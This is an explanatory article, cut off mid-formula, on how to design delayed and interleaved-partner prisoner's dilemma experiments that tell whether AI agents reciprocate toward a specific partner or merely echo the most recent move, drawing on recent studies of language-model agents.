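# Delayed and interleaved-partner tests of whom an AI agent reciprocates

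## What is being tested, and why is one partner with no delay not enough?

Reciprocity means helping those who have helped you. Biologists and economists have studied it in animals and people for decades, and since about 2023 researchers have looked for it in AI agents. These are programs, now mostly built on large language models, that act for a user by doing things like negotiating a price or sharing out work with other agents. Many of them cooperate with a partner who has just cooperated and stop cooperating with one who has just failed to. They may be returning a favour, or one cooperative move may simply make another more likely, no matter who made the first, because a language model produces text by continuing the text it is given.

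The difference has no practical effect while an agent has only one partner. It matters when the agent deals with several at once, because an agent that copies the latest move will punish one supplier for what another did.

### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The points below are those the political scientist Robert Axelrod used in two computer tournaments in the 1980s. The "focal agent" is the agent the experimenter is testing.

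| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Focal agent cooperates** | 3 points each | focal agent 0, partner 5 |
| **Focal agent defects** | focal agent 5, partner 0 | 1 point each |

Whatever the partner does, the focal agent earns more by defecting: 5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0. The same holds for the partner, so two players who each follow their own interest end up with 1 point apiece when they could have had 3. In a single game there is little more to say. In a repeated game with the same partner, each player can make its next move depend on what the other did last, and cooperation can pay. (The repeated version also requires that two rounds of mutual cooperation, worth 6 points to each player, beat taking turns at exploiting each other, worth 5.)

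Tit-for-tat, the best-known strategy for the repeated game, cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. It won both of Axelrod's tournaments. Knight, Campbell and colleagues got the 63 original programs working again and reran the second tournament 25,000 times (*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, 2025). Tit-for-tat won 63% of the runs, but the original set of opponents suited it unusually well.

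The program, the most famous reciprocator in the literature, has a single working line, which sets its next move equal to the opponent's previous move. Every program in the tournament received the same few inputs: the opponent's last move, its own last move, the two scores, the turn number and a random number. None of these identified the opponent, but this wasn't necessary because each match had only two players.

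### How a language model plays

A language model playing this game normally knows about earlier rounds only through its context window, the text it can take into account when it produces its next words. The experimenter therefore writes everything out again before each round. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) used a three-part prompt from *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues): the rules, then the history of past rounds, then a request for the next move. The model answers with a neutral letter such as J or F, so that the words "cooperate" and "defect" cannot sway it.

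The history part of the prompt varies from study to study. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used a rolling window of the ten most recent rounds. The prompt in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) included the last few rounds and a running count of how often each player had chosen each action. A typical line, from a prompt in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), is "Round 2: You played action A, and Player 1 played action A." Because the agent's own move comes first in each line, the last move in the history is always the partner's.

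### Six explanations for a cooperative move

Suppose the partner cooperated in the last round and the focal agent now cooperates. Most people would explain this as *direct reciprocity*, in which the agent helps this partner because this partner helped it before. In *generalized reciprocity*, the agent helps anyone after someone has helped it, as a driver whom a stranger has let into traffic may let in the next car. Schweinfurth and Call (2019), in *Reciprocity*, a review of the psychology behind such exchanges, contrast "because you helped me" with "because I was helped by someone". Only direct reciprocity requires a record of who helped.

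*Echoing* requires even less, because the agent only repeats the most recent move visible in its context, whoever made it. The move need not have benefited the agent, and could even come from a game between two strangers. Echoing is plausible in language models. In the 100-round choice tasks of *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025), the models' decisions matched a simple rule based on the most recent round 78% to 91% of the time on average, and the models showed a much stronger recency bias than people did.

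*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports a cruder kind of copying in small models, which repeat a failed software command after seeing it fail. Most of the damage came from having the command in the context (21.7 of 23.9 units on the study's scale for the smallest model, and 9.9 of 13.9 for one over three times its size), and much less came from the note marking it as a failure. These models have under half a billion parameters, far fewer than leading models have, and neither study was about favours. The two studies make echoing plausible, but they don't show that any agent in a prisoner's dilemma does it.

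The agent may also ignore everyone else's last move and tend to repeat its own, which is called *persistence*. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five commercial models each played ten-round games against a copy of themselves. In all five, the model's own last move had more bearing on its next move than the partner's last move did, though only modestly more for Claude Haiku 4.5. Persistence can be mistaken for a response to the partner, and separating the two takes some care.

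A *fixed tendency to cooperate* is even simpler: the agent cooperates at some steady rate whatever happens. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds when they kept the same partner and in 28.5% when the experimenters shuffled partners. The Qwen model cooperated in every round under both arrangements. If it had been tested only with a cooperative partner, it would have seemed to be reciprocating.

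The last explanation is a *response to the overall tally*, where the agent responds to the share of cooperative moves in the whole record and gives the latest move no special weight. Some of Axelrod's entrants worked partly in this way. From the 26th move onwards, one by Danny Champion defected only if the opponent had just defected, had cooperated less than 60% of the time overall, and had also lost a random draw weighted by that rate. Language models show a related tendency. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) padded a record of past choices with up to 100 repeats of one action and found that models tended to pick the frequent action even when the record contained a better one. Further training by trial and error weakened this tendency but did not remove it. The repeated action was supposedly the model's own, so the result is as much evidence of persistence as of a response to a partner's tally.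 Still, a prompt like the one in *Nicer Than Humans* gives the model a ready-made tally.

### Five rounds against one partner

In this example, a scripted partner, whose moves the experimenter has fixed in advance, plays cooperate, cooperate, defect, cooperate, cooperate (C, C, D, C, C). The table shows what each explanation predicts the focal agent will do if it cooperates in the first round and responds to each of the partner's moves in the next round. Under the tally rule, the agent cooperates as long as more than half of the partner's moves so far were cooperative.

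| Round | Partner's move | Direct reciprocity | Generalized reciprocity | Echoing | Tally, persistence or fixed tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | C | C | C | C | C |
| 3 | D | C | C | C | C |
| 4 | C | D | D | D | C |
| 5 | C | C | C | C | C |

A single partner with a well-chosen script can still be useful. An agent that defects in round 4 is reacting to the partner's defection in round 3, which counts against a pure tally rule, pure persistence and a fixed tendency to cooperate.

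But the columns for direct reciprocity, generalized reciprocity and echoing are the same in every row, and no change of script or number of extra rounds will distinguish them. Under direct reciprocity, the agent's move depends on the last move *by this partner*, while under echoing it depends on the last move *by anyone*. With one partner and an immediate reply, these are the same move, so any sequence of choices that fits one rule fits the other exactly.

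Asking the agent for its reasons does not solve this problem. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked for explanations in separate runs of a 20-round game against a single computer-controlled counterpart, and the explanations mentioned the counterpart's strategy, its reputation and the emotion on its face. An agent may well write that it is defecting because the other player defected, but in a game with only one other player, it has nobody else to mention.

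### The reciprocity index

Researchers usually sum up an agent's responsiveness in one number, the reciprocity index:

index = P(cooperate | partner cooperated last round) − P(cooperate | partner defected last round)

The vertical bar means "given that". Tit-for-tat cooperates with probability 1 after its partner cooperates and 0 after its partner defects, so its index is 1, or 100 in percentage points. An agent that always cooperates or always defects scores 0, because its behaviour doesn't depend on its partner's. A forgiving version of tit-for-tat that always cooperates after cooperation, and also cooperates after 30% of defections, would score 70. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) calls the same quantity the "degree of reciprocity".

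The widest set of figures comes from Affonso, who tested 25 models from seven developers. He pooled the results over ten cooperation games, four of them versions of the prisoner's dilemma, and over all the opponents that each model met. Five of the 25 show the range:

| Model | Cooperated after cooperation | Cooperated after defection | Index (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% | 88.3 |
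| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 50.7% | 22.8% | 27.9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% | −7.9 |

Affonso describes Claude Opus 4.6 as playing close to tit-for-tat. GPT-5 Nano defected almost regardless of what its partner did. Llama 3.3 70B cooperated more often with partners who had just defected, and Affonso could not tell whether this came from something the model absorbed in training or from a quirk of the training method.

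A high index is weaker evidence of reciprocity than it looks, partly because it pools rounds from different games. Suppose an agent ignores its partner, cooperating throughout half of its ten-round games and defecting throughout the other half. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, which was among Affonso's opponents, it also cooperates throughout the cooperative games. In the others, it cooperates once and then defects for the remaining nine rounds. Across all pairs of successive rounds, the agent cooperates after 90% of the partner's cooperative moves and after none of its defections. The agent's index is therefore 90, slightly above that of Claude Opus 4.6, even though only the partner reciprocated.

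Claude Opus 4.6 did not settle on one move for a whole game. It cooperated in 100% of first rounds and 70.8% of second rounds. Affonso also reports that the leading Anthropic models cooperated fully with a partner that always cooperated and much less with one that always defected, so something about the partner's moves was driving their choices. But the index does not show whether the model treated those moves as the conduct of a particular partner, because an agent that perfectly echoed the moves it saw would have scored 100. Affonso's prompt told each model that it would play all ten rounds "with the same player", and the history contained no other player's moves.

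Other recent measures have the same gap. *CoopEval* (2026) breaks down each model's actions by what its co-player did in the previous round, which provides the data needed for the same index. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) compares cooperation after mutual cooperation with cooperation after the partner has exploited the agent. This is an improvement because the agent's own previous move was cooperative in both cases, so persistence cannot explain the difference. But its agents also faced one opponent at a time, for 30 rounds, with no history of anyone else. de Melo and colleagues found that newer reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, relied mainly on the counterpart's strategy and reputation. With a single counterpart, that finding cannot distinguish a model that keeps track of partners from one that responds to whatever came last.

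The same problem arises in research on animal behaviour. The least demanding mechanism that Schweinfurth and Call describe is a fixed response, in which an organism helps as soon as it is helped, without processing any information. Their example is the exchange between plants and the fungi on their roots. They expect this mechanism mostly where there is no time delay and no choice of partner, and the standard language-model experiment meets both conditions.

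Experimenters can change either condition. They can delay the agent's next chance to respond to a partner's act by several rounds, so that the act is no longer the latest thing in the context. Or they can interleave rounds with several partners in one context, so that the current partner's last move sometimes differs from the latest move by anyone else.

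## What does a delay between a favour and the chance to return it show?

In a delayed-response test, a partner either helps the focal agent or doesn't, and the agent has to get through other material before it can respond. If it still treats a partner who helped differently from one who didn't, it is responding to something older than the last thing it read. How much this shows depends mostly on what the experimenter chooses as the intervening material.

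### The design

Each trial has three steps:

1. The experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether a scripted partner, A, cooperates (a favour) or defects (no favour).
2. L filler rounds follow, where L is the lag. The filler is the same whichever way the coin fell.
3. The focal agent meets A again and chooses whether to cooperate.

After many trials, each in a fresh context, the experimenter calculates the delayed effect at that lag:

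delayed effect = P(cooperate | favour) − P(cooperate | no favour)

With L = 0 the agent replies immediately, and the formula looks just like the reciprocity index. But in the index, the partner's moves can depend on what the agent did earlier, which is how an agent that ignored its partner could score 90. The coin toss doesn't depend on anything the agent did, so any difference between the two groups of trials comes from the favour or from chance.

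Chance can account for a large part of the effect measured after a delay. With 50 trials in each group, the standard error of that effect can be as high as 0.10, so a true effect of 0.10 would be hard to tell from noise. With 400 trials in each group, the standard error is at most about 0.035.

The favour also affects the agent's score. Under Axelrod's payoffs, an agent that cooperates with A gets 3 points if A cooperates and 0 if A defects. If the final prompt includes a running total, the agent could respond to those 3 points without any record of who provided them, so leaving the total out is safer.

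### What to put in the gap

The table compares three kinds of filler. "Direct reciprocity" here means tit-for-tat applied to each partner separately.

| Filler | Direct reciprocity predicts | Echoing predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated text | lasting effect | lasting effect |
| Further moves by A | no effect | no effect |
| Moves by other partners | lasting effect | no effect |

If unrelated text, such as a recipe or a news story, fills the delay, A's move is still the latest move in the context. An agent that repeats the latest move therefore behaves exactly like one that returns A's favour. Such a delay can show whether a response persists after the intervening text, but not whether the agent is returning the favour or repeating the latest move.

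*Further moves by A* cause a different problem. If A's coin-toss move is followed by cooperate, defect, cooperate, a tit-for-tat player responds only to the final cooperation, so it behaves the same whether or not A did it a favour at the start. An experimenter who took this zero effect as evidence against reciprocity would have to say that tit-for-tat does not reciprocate.

Moves by other partners separate direct reciprocity from echoing. Suppose partners X, Y and Z each defect against the focal agent after A's move. An echoing agent then defects against A whether or not A did it a favour, so the delayed effect is 0. A direct reciprocator cooperates with A only if A did it a favour, so the effect is 1. The predicted effects are also 0 and 1 if X, Y and Z all cooperate instead.

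The test can distinguish direct from generalized reciprocity because X, Y and Z play against the focal agent. Their defections are the most recent treatment it has received, so an agent that passes on its latest treatment will show no effect of A's favour. If the agent only watched them play each other, A's favour would still be the last thing anyone did for it, and generalized reciprocity would predict the same lasting effect as direct reciprocity.

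An agent that responds to the overall tally of moves is harder to rule out. If the filler is one cooperation and one defection, A's move decides whether most moves are cooperative, so an agent following a majority rule would appear to reciprocate directly. Using three defections as filler avoids this, because cooperation is in the minority whatever A does, but an agent that cooperates more as the share of cooperative moves rises could still show a small effect. One check is to decide X's move by coin toss and keep A's fixed. An agent that responds to the tally should react about as much to X's favour as to A's, while one that keeps track of A should not react to X's at all. Fully interleaved schedules extend this check.

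A zero effect with this filler is ambiguous. The agent may not reciprocate, or it may have lost track of who did what.

### How a favour can last without any memory of it

Even with other partners in the gap, the favour can reach the final choice through the focal agent's own moves. The numbers here are an illustration. Suppose a favour from A raises the agent's chance of cooperating in the very next round, against X, from 0.20 to 0.80. From then on the agent ignores everyone and looks only at its own last move, which it repeats with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. If its chance of cooperating in one round is p, its chance in the next is

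0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

so the gap between the two groups shrinks to 0.8 of its size each round.

| Choice | After a favour | After no favour | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against X | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| Against Y | 0.740 | 0.260 | 0.480 |
| Against Z | 0.692 | 0.308 | 0.384 |
| Against A again | 0.654 | 0.346 | 0.307 |

When the agent meets A again, a difference of about 0.31 remains (0.60 × 0.8³). The agent has used no information about A since its first choice, though this difference could easily be mistaken for a remembered favour.

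The starting figure of 0.60 is realistic for some models. Affonso measured immediate responses of 49 points for GPT-4o, 63 for Qwen 3.5 Flash and 71 for GPT-4.1, though without randomising the partner's moves. Han and colleagues provide measured figures to compare with the illustration's persistence of 0.8. They calculated how much more often each model cooperated after its own cooperation than after its own defection, and did the same for the partner's last move. The last column below applies the illustration's arithmetic to their figures.

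| Model | Response to partner's last move | Persistence | Left after three filler rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.243 | 0.288 | 0.006 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.141 | 0.277 | 0.003 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.169 | 0.573 | 0.032 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.189 | 0.690 | 0.062 |
| Qwen3 235B | −0.095 | 0.749 | −0.040 |

On these figures, the carry-over would be small, and negligible for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano. It could be even smaller, because the persistence figures are descriptive and probably overstate how much one choice influences the next. Han and colleagues told some agents they were cooperative and others they were selfish, and at most payoff scales Qwen cooperated 68 points more often under the "selfish" instruction. An agent that cooperates throughout some games and defects throughout others will look persistent even if no choice affects the next. The risk of carry-over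 is greatest for a model that combines a strong immediate response with strong persistence, as in the illustration.

Looking only at rounds in which the two players made different moves doesn't remove the effect of persistence. Han and colleagues note that cooperation after "I cooperated, you defected" minus cooperation after "I defected, you cooperated" equals persistence minus reciprocity. Researchers who read this difference as a measure of reciprocity can mistake a mildly reciprocal but very persistent agent for one that reacts against its partner.

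Carry-over can also change sign. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open models (7 to 9 billion parameters) play copies of themselves in four repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma. On average the agents changed their move from one round to the next 63.8% of the time, and Qwen 2.5 7B did so 94.4% of the time. If an agent switches that often regardless of its last move, each round multiplies the initial difference by 0.056 − 0.944, or about −0.89, so a difference of 0.60 becomes −0.53, then 0.47, then −0.42. The agent would seem to reward the favour after two filler rounds and punish it after three. Testing both odd and even lags would reveal this alternation.

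Whether the agents can talk also matters. Lorè and colleagues found that average switching fell to 18.9% when each agent could send a one-sentence message before every round. An experimenter who allows messages in only some conditions may therefore change the carry-over without meaning to.

The remedy is to stop the focal agent from making free choices during the lag. It can sit out, but then A's favour remains the last thing anyone did for it. A better option is for the experimenter to script the agent's moves and use the same ones in both groups of trials. This is easy with a language model because the history is only text. Persistence may still affect the final choice, but it affects both groups equally and so cancels out of the difference. The experimenter also has to remove any reasoning the agent wrote along the way, since a note such as "A helped me, so I'll cooperate" would remind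 it of the favour. The drawback of scripting is that the agent reads a record of choices it might never have made.

### Responding to older moves

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, used scripted histories of this kind with a single partner. They told each model what both players had done in the last one or two rounds and asked for its next choice, 50 times per history. The two-round histories amount to a delayed-response test with L = 1, in which the filler is another move by the same partner.

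When the models saw one round in which they had cooperated, all five cooperated every time if the partner had also cooperated. If the partner had defected, four of them never cooperated, and Llama 3.3 70B cooperated in 13 of 50 trials. The immediate effect of the partner's move was therefore 1.00 for four models and 0.74 for Llama.

When the models saw two rounds and the later one was mutual cooperation, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama cooperated whatever had happened in the earlier round, so the delayed effect was zero. Only Claude Sonnet 4 still defected if the partner had exploited it two rounds before. The settings made the models' answers nearly deterministic, so 50 trials of one prompt provide much less evidence than 50 independent observations. Tit-for-tat would also produce a delayed effect of zero, so the results from the other four models are not evidence against reciprocity.

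In *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) worked out the theory for players who do look further back. A *reactive-n* strategy sets a probability of cooperating for every possible sequence of the partner's last n moves. Tit-for-tat needs only n = 1. Strategies with n = 2 include tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, and two-tits-for-tat, which cooperates only after two cooperations in a row. The table gives the delayed effect of the partner's older move under each strategy.

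| Strategy | Partner's latest move was C | Partner's latest move was D |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-two-tats | 0 | 1 |
| Two-tits-for-tat | 1 | 0 |

An experimenter who uses only cooperative filler will miss tit-for-two-tats entirely, and one who uses only defections will miss two-tits-for-tat.

Glynatsi and colleagues also asked which of these strategies can sustain full cooperation, meaning that a partner can do no better than cooperate throughout. They used a simplified prisoner's dilemma in which a player who cooperates loses c and gives the other player b. Counting strategies respond only to how many of the last n moves were cooperative, regardless of order. For these strategies, the highest chance of cooperating that can sustain full cooperation starts at 1 and falls by c/(nb) for each defection in memory. If b is twice c and the player remembers four rounds, each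 defection lowers the limit by 0.125.

A player at that limit would show a delayed effect of 0.125 at lags of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and none at a lag of 4, when the player no longer remembers the act. With persistence, the effect fades gradually instead, so measuring it at several lags helps distinguish the two. However, a prompt that shows only the last few rounds also produces a sudden drop, whatever the agent's strategy. If the player remembered ten rounds, the effect would be only 0.05, which a small experiment could easily miss.

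The order of a partner's past moves does not matter in the condition for counting strategies, but it did matter in simulations. When Glynatsi and colleagues had strategies with n = 2 compete and spread in a population of 100, the successful ones tended to react more strongly to a defection in the last round than to one two rounds back. Random mutation rarely produces a strategy that always cooperates with a cooperator, and among the slightly imperfect strategies that do arise, those that punish immediately are harder to replace. But when players sometimes make mistakes, some strategies that punish after a delay can also sustain cooperation. Theory therefore doesn't settle how strongly a good reciprocator should respond to an older move by the same partner.

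### Taking turns

A delay often turns a simultaneous game into one in which the players take turns, with A acting first and the focal agent answering later. This can change the outcome even if nobody forgets anything. Suppose two tit-for-tat players are cooperating and one defects by mistake. If they move simultaneously, each player then defects every other round, while the other cooperates. If they take turns, the second player answers the mistake by defecting, the first defects in response, and neither cooperates again.

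Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, modelled players who take turns and respond to their partner's last action and their own action before that. Earlier studies with fixed payoffs had found similar levels of cooperation whether players took turns or moved simultaneously. In their model, the players' actions improved or degraded a shared environment, which set the benefit of cooperating, and turn-taking generally lowered cooperation. The exception was an environment that always got worse after the last player to move defected, and had at most a moderate chance of recovering when cooperation followed defection.

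These were simulated populations of simple strategies, so the results don't predict what a language model will do, but they are a reason to use the same order of play at every lag. If players move simultaneously only in the L = 0 condition, a drop in cooperation at longer lags may come from the change in the order of play rather than the delay.

### Rounds, tokens and seconds

A lag can be measured in rounds, in tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes) or in seconds. Three rounds take up 36 words in the one-line format quoted earlier, but can take up thousands if the players exchange messages and the agent's reasoning stays in the context. Unless the experimenter keeps the number of tokens the same across lags, an effect that seems to fade with more rounds may be fading with more text.

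People's and animals' memories of a favour fade during a delay, but a language model given the same prompt a second or a week later has the same text to work from. The delay can affect the model only if the prompt changes, for example because it includes timestamps or because the game has continued.

In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (February 2026), Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata had two agents play a continuous prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds. Both agents ran on GPT-5-mini or both on Claude Sonnet 4, and each could change its move every second. A change took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a delay of between 0 and 20 seconds. In the prompt, the researchers mentioned the delay, showed changes of move from the past 15 seconds and instructed each agent to maximise its own reward. They also gave both agents the same highly agreeable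 personality. They ran ten trials at each delay and scored the last 20 seconds of each trial.

Mutual cooperation was highest with no delay, fell sharply at 5 and 10 seconds, and partly recovered at 15 and 20. Mutual defection hardly changed, so the drop in mutual cooperation mostly reflected a rise in exploitation, where one agent defected while the other cooperated. Exploitation was most common at the middle delays.

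Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the fall in cooperation to slow retaliation. A defector could collect the higher payoff for several seconds before the other agent responded, and one agent wrote of its partner, "They didn't retaliate against my defection", before choosing to defect. This fits earlier experiments with people, in which mutual cooperation rose as players became able to react faster. The researchers attribute the recovery at long delays to the agents' agreeableness. In their account, the agents tended to return to cooperation soon after defecting, and retaliation was so slow that long chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation rarely started. A simple simulation that combined tit-for-tat with a tendency to defect that grew with the delay produced a similar U-shaped curve.

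The 15-second history may also have contributed to the recovery. With a 20-second delay, an agent's defection has dropped out of the prompt by the time the other agent's retaliation can appear there. With a 15-second delay, the defection is about to drop out, and with a delay of 5 or 10 seconds it is still there. Nishimoto and colleagues did not vary the length of the history, so their results cannot separate this explanation from their own.

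The experiment tests whether agents exploit slow replies. It shows little about memory for favours, because the delay came before the other agent's move became visible, and the agent could respond within a second of seeing it. There was also only one partner, whose moves the experimenters did not randomise, so echoing could explain the replies equally well.

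## What does interleaving several partners show?

In an interleaved test, the focal agent plays with several scripted partners in a single context and faces one of them in each round. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) describes a situation that shows why this is useful. Bob plays tit-for-tat with both Alice and Charlie. Alice cooperated the last time she met Bob, but Bob has since met Charlie, who defected. When Bob next faces Alice, he cooperates if he is responding to her last move, but defects if he is responding to the most recent move by either partner.

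### Shared context, separate choices

In an interleaved-partner test, the partners have to share one context, and the agent has to make a separate choice for each of them. Many experiments with several players lack one of these two features.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) follows common practice in its repeated prisoner's dilemma, where one agent plays ten-round games against four fixed policies, including tit-for-tat. Because each game has only two players, using four opponents separates echoing from direct reciprocity no better than using one.

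Network games put several partners in one context but don't allow a separate choice for each. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) repeated a large human experiment with nine open-weight models in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. In one version, 625 agents sat on a grid with four neighbours each. From the second round on, each agent read what each neighbour had just chosen and earned, so it had the information that direct reciprocity requires. But it then made one choice, GREEN (cooperate) or BROWN (defect), for all four neighbours. An agent with two cooperative neighbours and two defecting ones could not reward only the cooperative pair. The human players had faced the same restriction, as *Balancing selfishness and norm conformity can explain human behavior* (2016) notes in its analysis of the original data.

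Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues measured how an agent's chance of cooperating depended on its own last move and the share of its neighbours who had cooperated. An agent that remembers each neighbour can produce the same curve as one that only counts how many neighbours cooperated. In a control condition, the researchers rewired the network every round, so agents mostly faced new neighbours. Comparing this with the fixed network can show whether keeping the same neighbours matters, but not which neighbour an agent is responding to.

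Public goods games have the same drawback, because players pay into a pot that benefits everyone and so cannot contribute for one partner's benefit while withholding from another. In one study in *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), each model played such a game with three copies of itself.

### Conflict trials

Rossetti, Hauser and Hilbe (2025), in *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, modelled players who take part in two repeated games at once, each with a different partner, and choose separately in each. A strategy for one of these games needs four probabilities of cooperating, one for each combination of the two partners' last moves. The same four combinations describe an interleaved test:

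| Current partner's last move | Latest move by anyone else | Direct reciprocity | Echoing | Generalized reciprocity | Fixed tendency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | C | C | C | C | same rate |
| C | D | C | D | D | same rate |
| D | C | D | C | C | same rate |
| D | D | D | D | D | same rate |

The table applies when the agent faced a different partner in the previous round. If it faced the same partner, that partner also made the latest move, so all three responsive rules predict the same choice.

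The middle two rows are the conflict trials, where the current partner's last move differs from the latest move by anyone else. Some arithmetic shows why they matter. Write p_CD for the chance of cooperating when the current partner last cooperated and someone else has since defected, and name the other three cells in the same way. The partner effect is the average difference that the current partner's last move makes, and the outsider effect is the average difference that the other move makes:

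partner effect = ½[(p_CC + p_CD) − (p_DC + p_DD)]

outsider effect = ½[(p_CC + p_DC) − (p_CD + p_DD)]

A direct reciprocator has a partner effect of 1 and an outsider effect of 0, and an echoing agent has the reverse. Adding and subtracting the two lines gives:

p_CC − p_DD = partner effect + outsider effect

p_CD − p_DC = partner effect − outsider effect

Trials on which the two moves agree therefore measure only the sum of the effects, which is 1 for both rules. Conflict trials distinguish the rules because they measure the difference between the effects, which is 1 for direct reciprocity and −1 for echoing.

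A difference of 0 on conflict trials can come from an agent with a fixed tendency to cooperate, or from one that reciprocates directly on half its choices and echoes on the other half. The agreement trials separate these two, because p_CC − p_DD is 0 for the fixed agent and 1 for the mixed one. A third agent, which cooperates only if both moves were cooperative, also has a difference of 0 on conflict trials. It has the same partner and outsider effects as the mixed agent (0.5 each), but it never cooperates on a conflict trial, while the mixed agent cooperates on half of them. In simulations by Rossetti and colleagues, cooperative players came close to this strict rule when they played both games with the same partner. Experimenters should therefore report all four cells as well as the two average effects.

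Unscripted play produces few conflict trials when most partners cooperate. If each partner cooperates independently 90% of the time, the two moves differ on only 18% of trials (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An experimenter who scripts the partners' moves can make them differ on half or more of the trials.

### A schedule with four partners

In this example, the focal agent has met each of four partners (Ash, Elm, Oak and Yew) twice. The experimenter scripted both sides of the record.

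| Round | Partner faced | Focal agent's move | Partner's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ash | C | D |
| 2 | Elm | C | C |
| 3 | Oak | C | D |
| 4 | Yew | C | C |
| 5 | Ash | C | C |
| 6 | Elm | C | D |
| 7 | Oak | C | C |
| 8 | Yew | C | D |

The agent makes its first free choice in round 9. What it does under each rule depends on whom it faces:

| Partner faced in round 9 | Partner's last move | Direct reciprocity | Echoing or generalized reciprocity | Tally, persistence or fixed tendency |
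|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | C | C | D | same in every row |
| Elm | D | D | D | same in every row |
| Oak | C | C | D | same in every row |

Yew has just defected, so pairing the agent with Ash or Oak next creates a conflict trial. Pairing it with Yew would be uninformative because the latest move was Yew's own.

The experimenter fills the other two cells of the design by swapping Yew's two moves, so that Yew defects in round 4 and cooperates in round 8. Elm then provides the conflict trial, and Ash and Oak provide trials in which both moves were cooperative.

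This exchange keeps the total at four cooperations and four defections. Without it, changing Yew's latest move from D to C would also raise the overall share of cooperation. An agent that responds to the overall tally could then look like an echoing one, just as it could look like a direct reciprocator in the delayed test. Each partner in the schedule has cooperated exactly once, so an agent that responds to a separate tally for each partner would not produce a difference either.

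The focal agent cooperates in every scripted round, so persistence, whether general or specific to a partner, pushes equally towards cooperation in every row. If persistence is strong, it may mask other effects. A second set of trials can show the agent defecting throughout. This set also distinguishes tit-for-tat from win-stay, lose-shift, a rule that repeats a move after a good payoff and changes it after a poor one. The two rules predict the same choices when the agent has only cooperated. After a record of only defection, an agent that applies win-stay, lose-shift to each partner separately defects against Ash, whom it has just exploited for 5 points, and cooperates with Elm.

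Three filler rounds follow Ash's last move, and two follow Elm's. The experimenter can remove this small difference on average by swapping Ash and Elm in half the transcripts.

### The name-swap test

The most direct comparison uses the same eight-round transcript and changes only the partner's name in the final line, from "You are now playing with Ash" to "You are now playing with Elm".

name-swap effect = P(cooperate | final line names Ash) − P(cooperate | final line names Elm)

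In the schedule above, the effect is 1 for a direct reciprocator playing tit-for-tat. It is 0 for an echoing agent, because the latest move is Yew's defection in both prompts. It is also 0 for every other rule that ignores names, because the sequence is the same in both prompts. This includes rules that weight recent moves more than old ones, react to the agent's total score, or follow an unanticipated pattern in the sequence.

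An agent might treat Ash and Elm differently because it prefers one name, so the experimenter swaps the two names throughout the record in half the transcripts. The swap gives each name the other's history, so an agent that responds to the record switches which name it favours, while a preference for a name stays the same. Averaging over the two versions cancels that preference. Each pair of prompts should also come from a newly randomised transcript, because running one pair hundreds of times measures the agent's response to only one record.

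A zero effect does not prove that the agent fails to keep track of partners. In the schedule above, Ash defected and then cooperated, while Elm cooperated and then defected. Neither made the same move twice in a row, so an agent playing tit-for-two-tats would cooperate with both, and one playing two-tits-for-tat would defect against both. A second transcript, in which Ash cooperates twice and Elm defects twice, can make the test more likely to detect partner tracking in such agents. The overall tally still cannot explain a name-swap effect, since the original and swapped prompts contain the same moves.

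As in the delayed test, a zero may also mean that the agent has lost track of who did what. *The Good, the Bad, and the Rare* cites an experiment in which people made many errors even when they had to remember only each partner's last action.

A positive effect shows that the agent's choice depends on the record of the partner it faces, but not how the agent uses that record. A language model might find the last line that contains "Ash" and copy the move at the end of it. This partner-specific copying would produce exactly the same choices as tit-for-tat. An experimenter who wants to rule out literal copying can describe past moves by their results, such as "Ash's choice gave you 3 points", and ask the agent to answer with J or F. Ash's record then doesn't contain the answer, although the agent could still work out which letter corresponds to Ash's move.

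### More partners usually means longer delays

Adding partners seems a natural way to make the test harder, and biologists have used four partners with rats. But the number of partners also affects how long a favour has to last. In the model by Reiter and colleagues, a random pair of players meets at each step. If a focal agent likewise meets one of K partners at random in each round, the probability that it next meets Ash exactly n rounds later is

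(1/K)(1 − 1/K)^(n−1)

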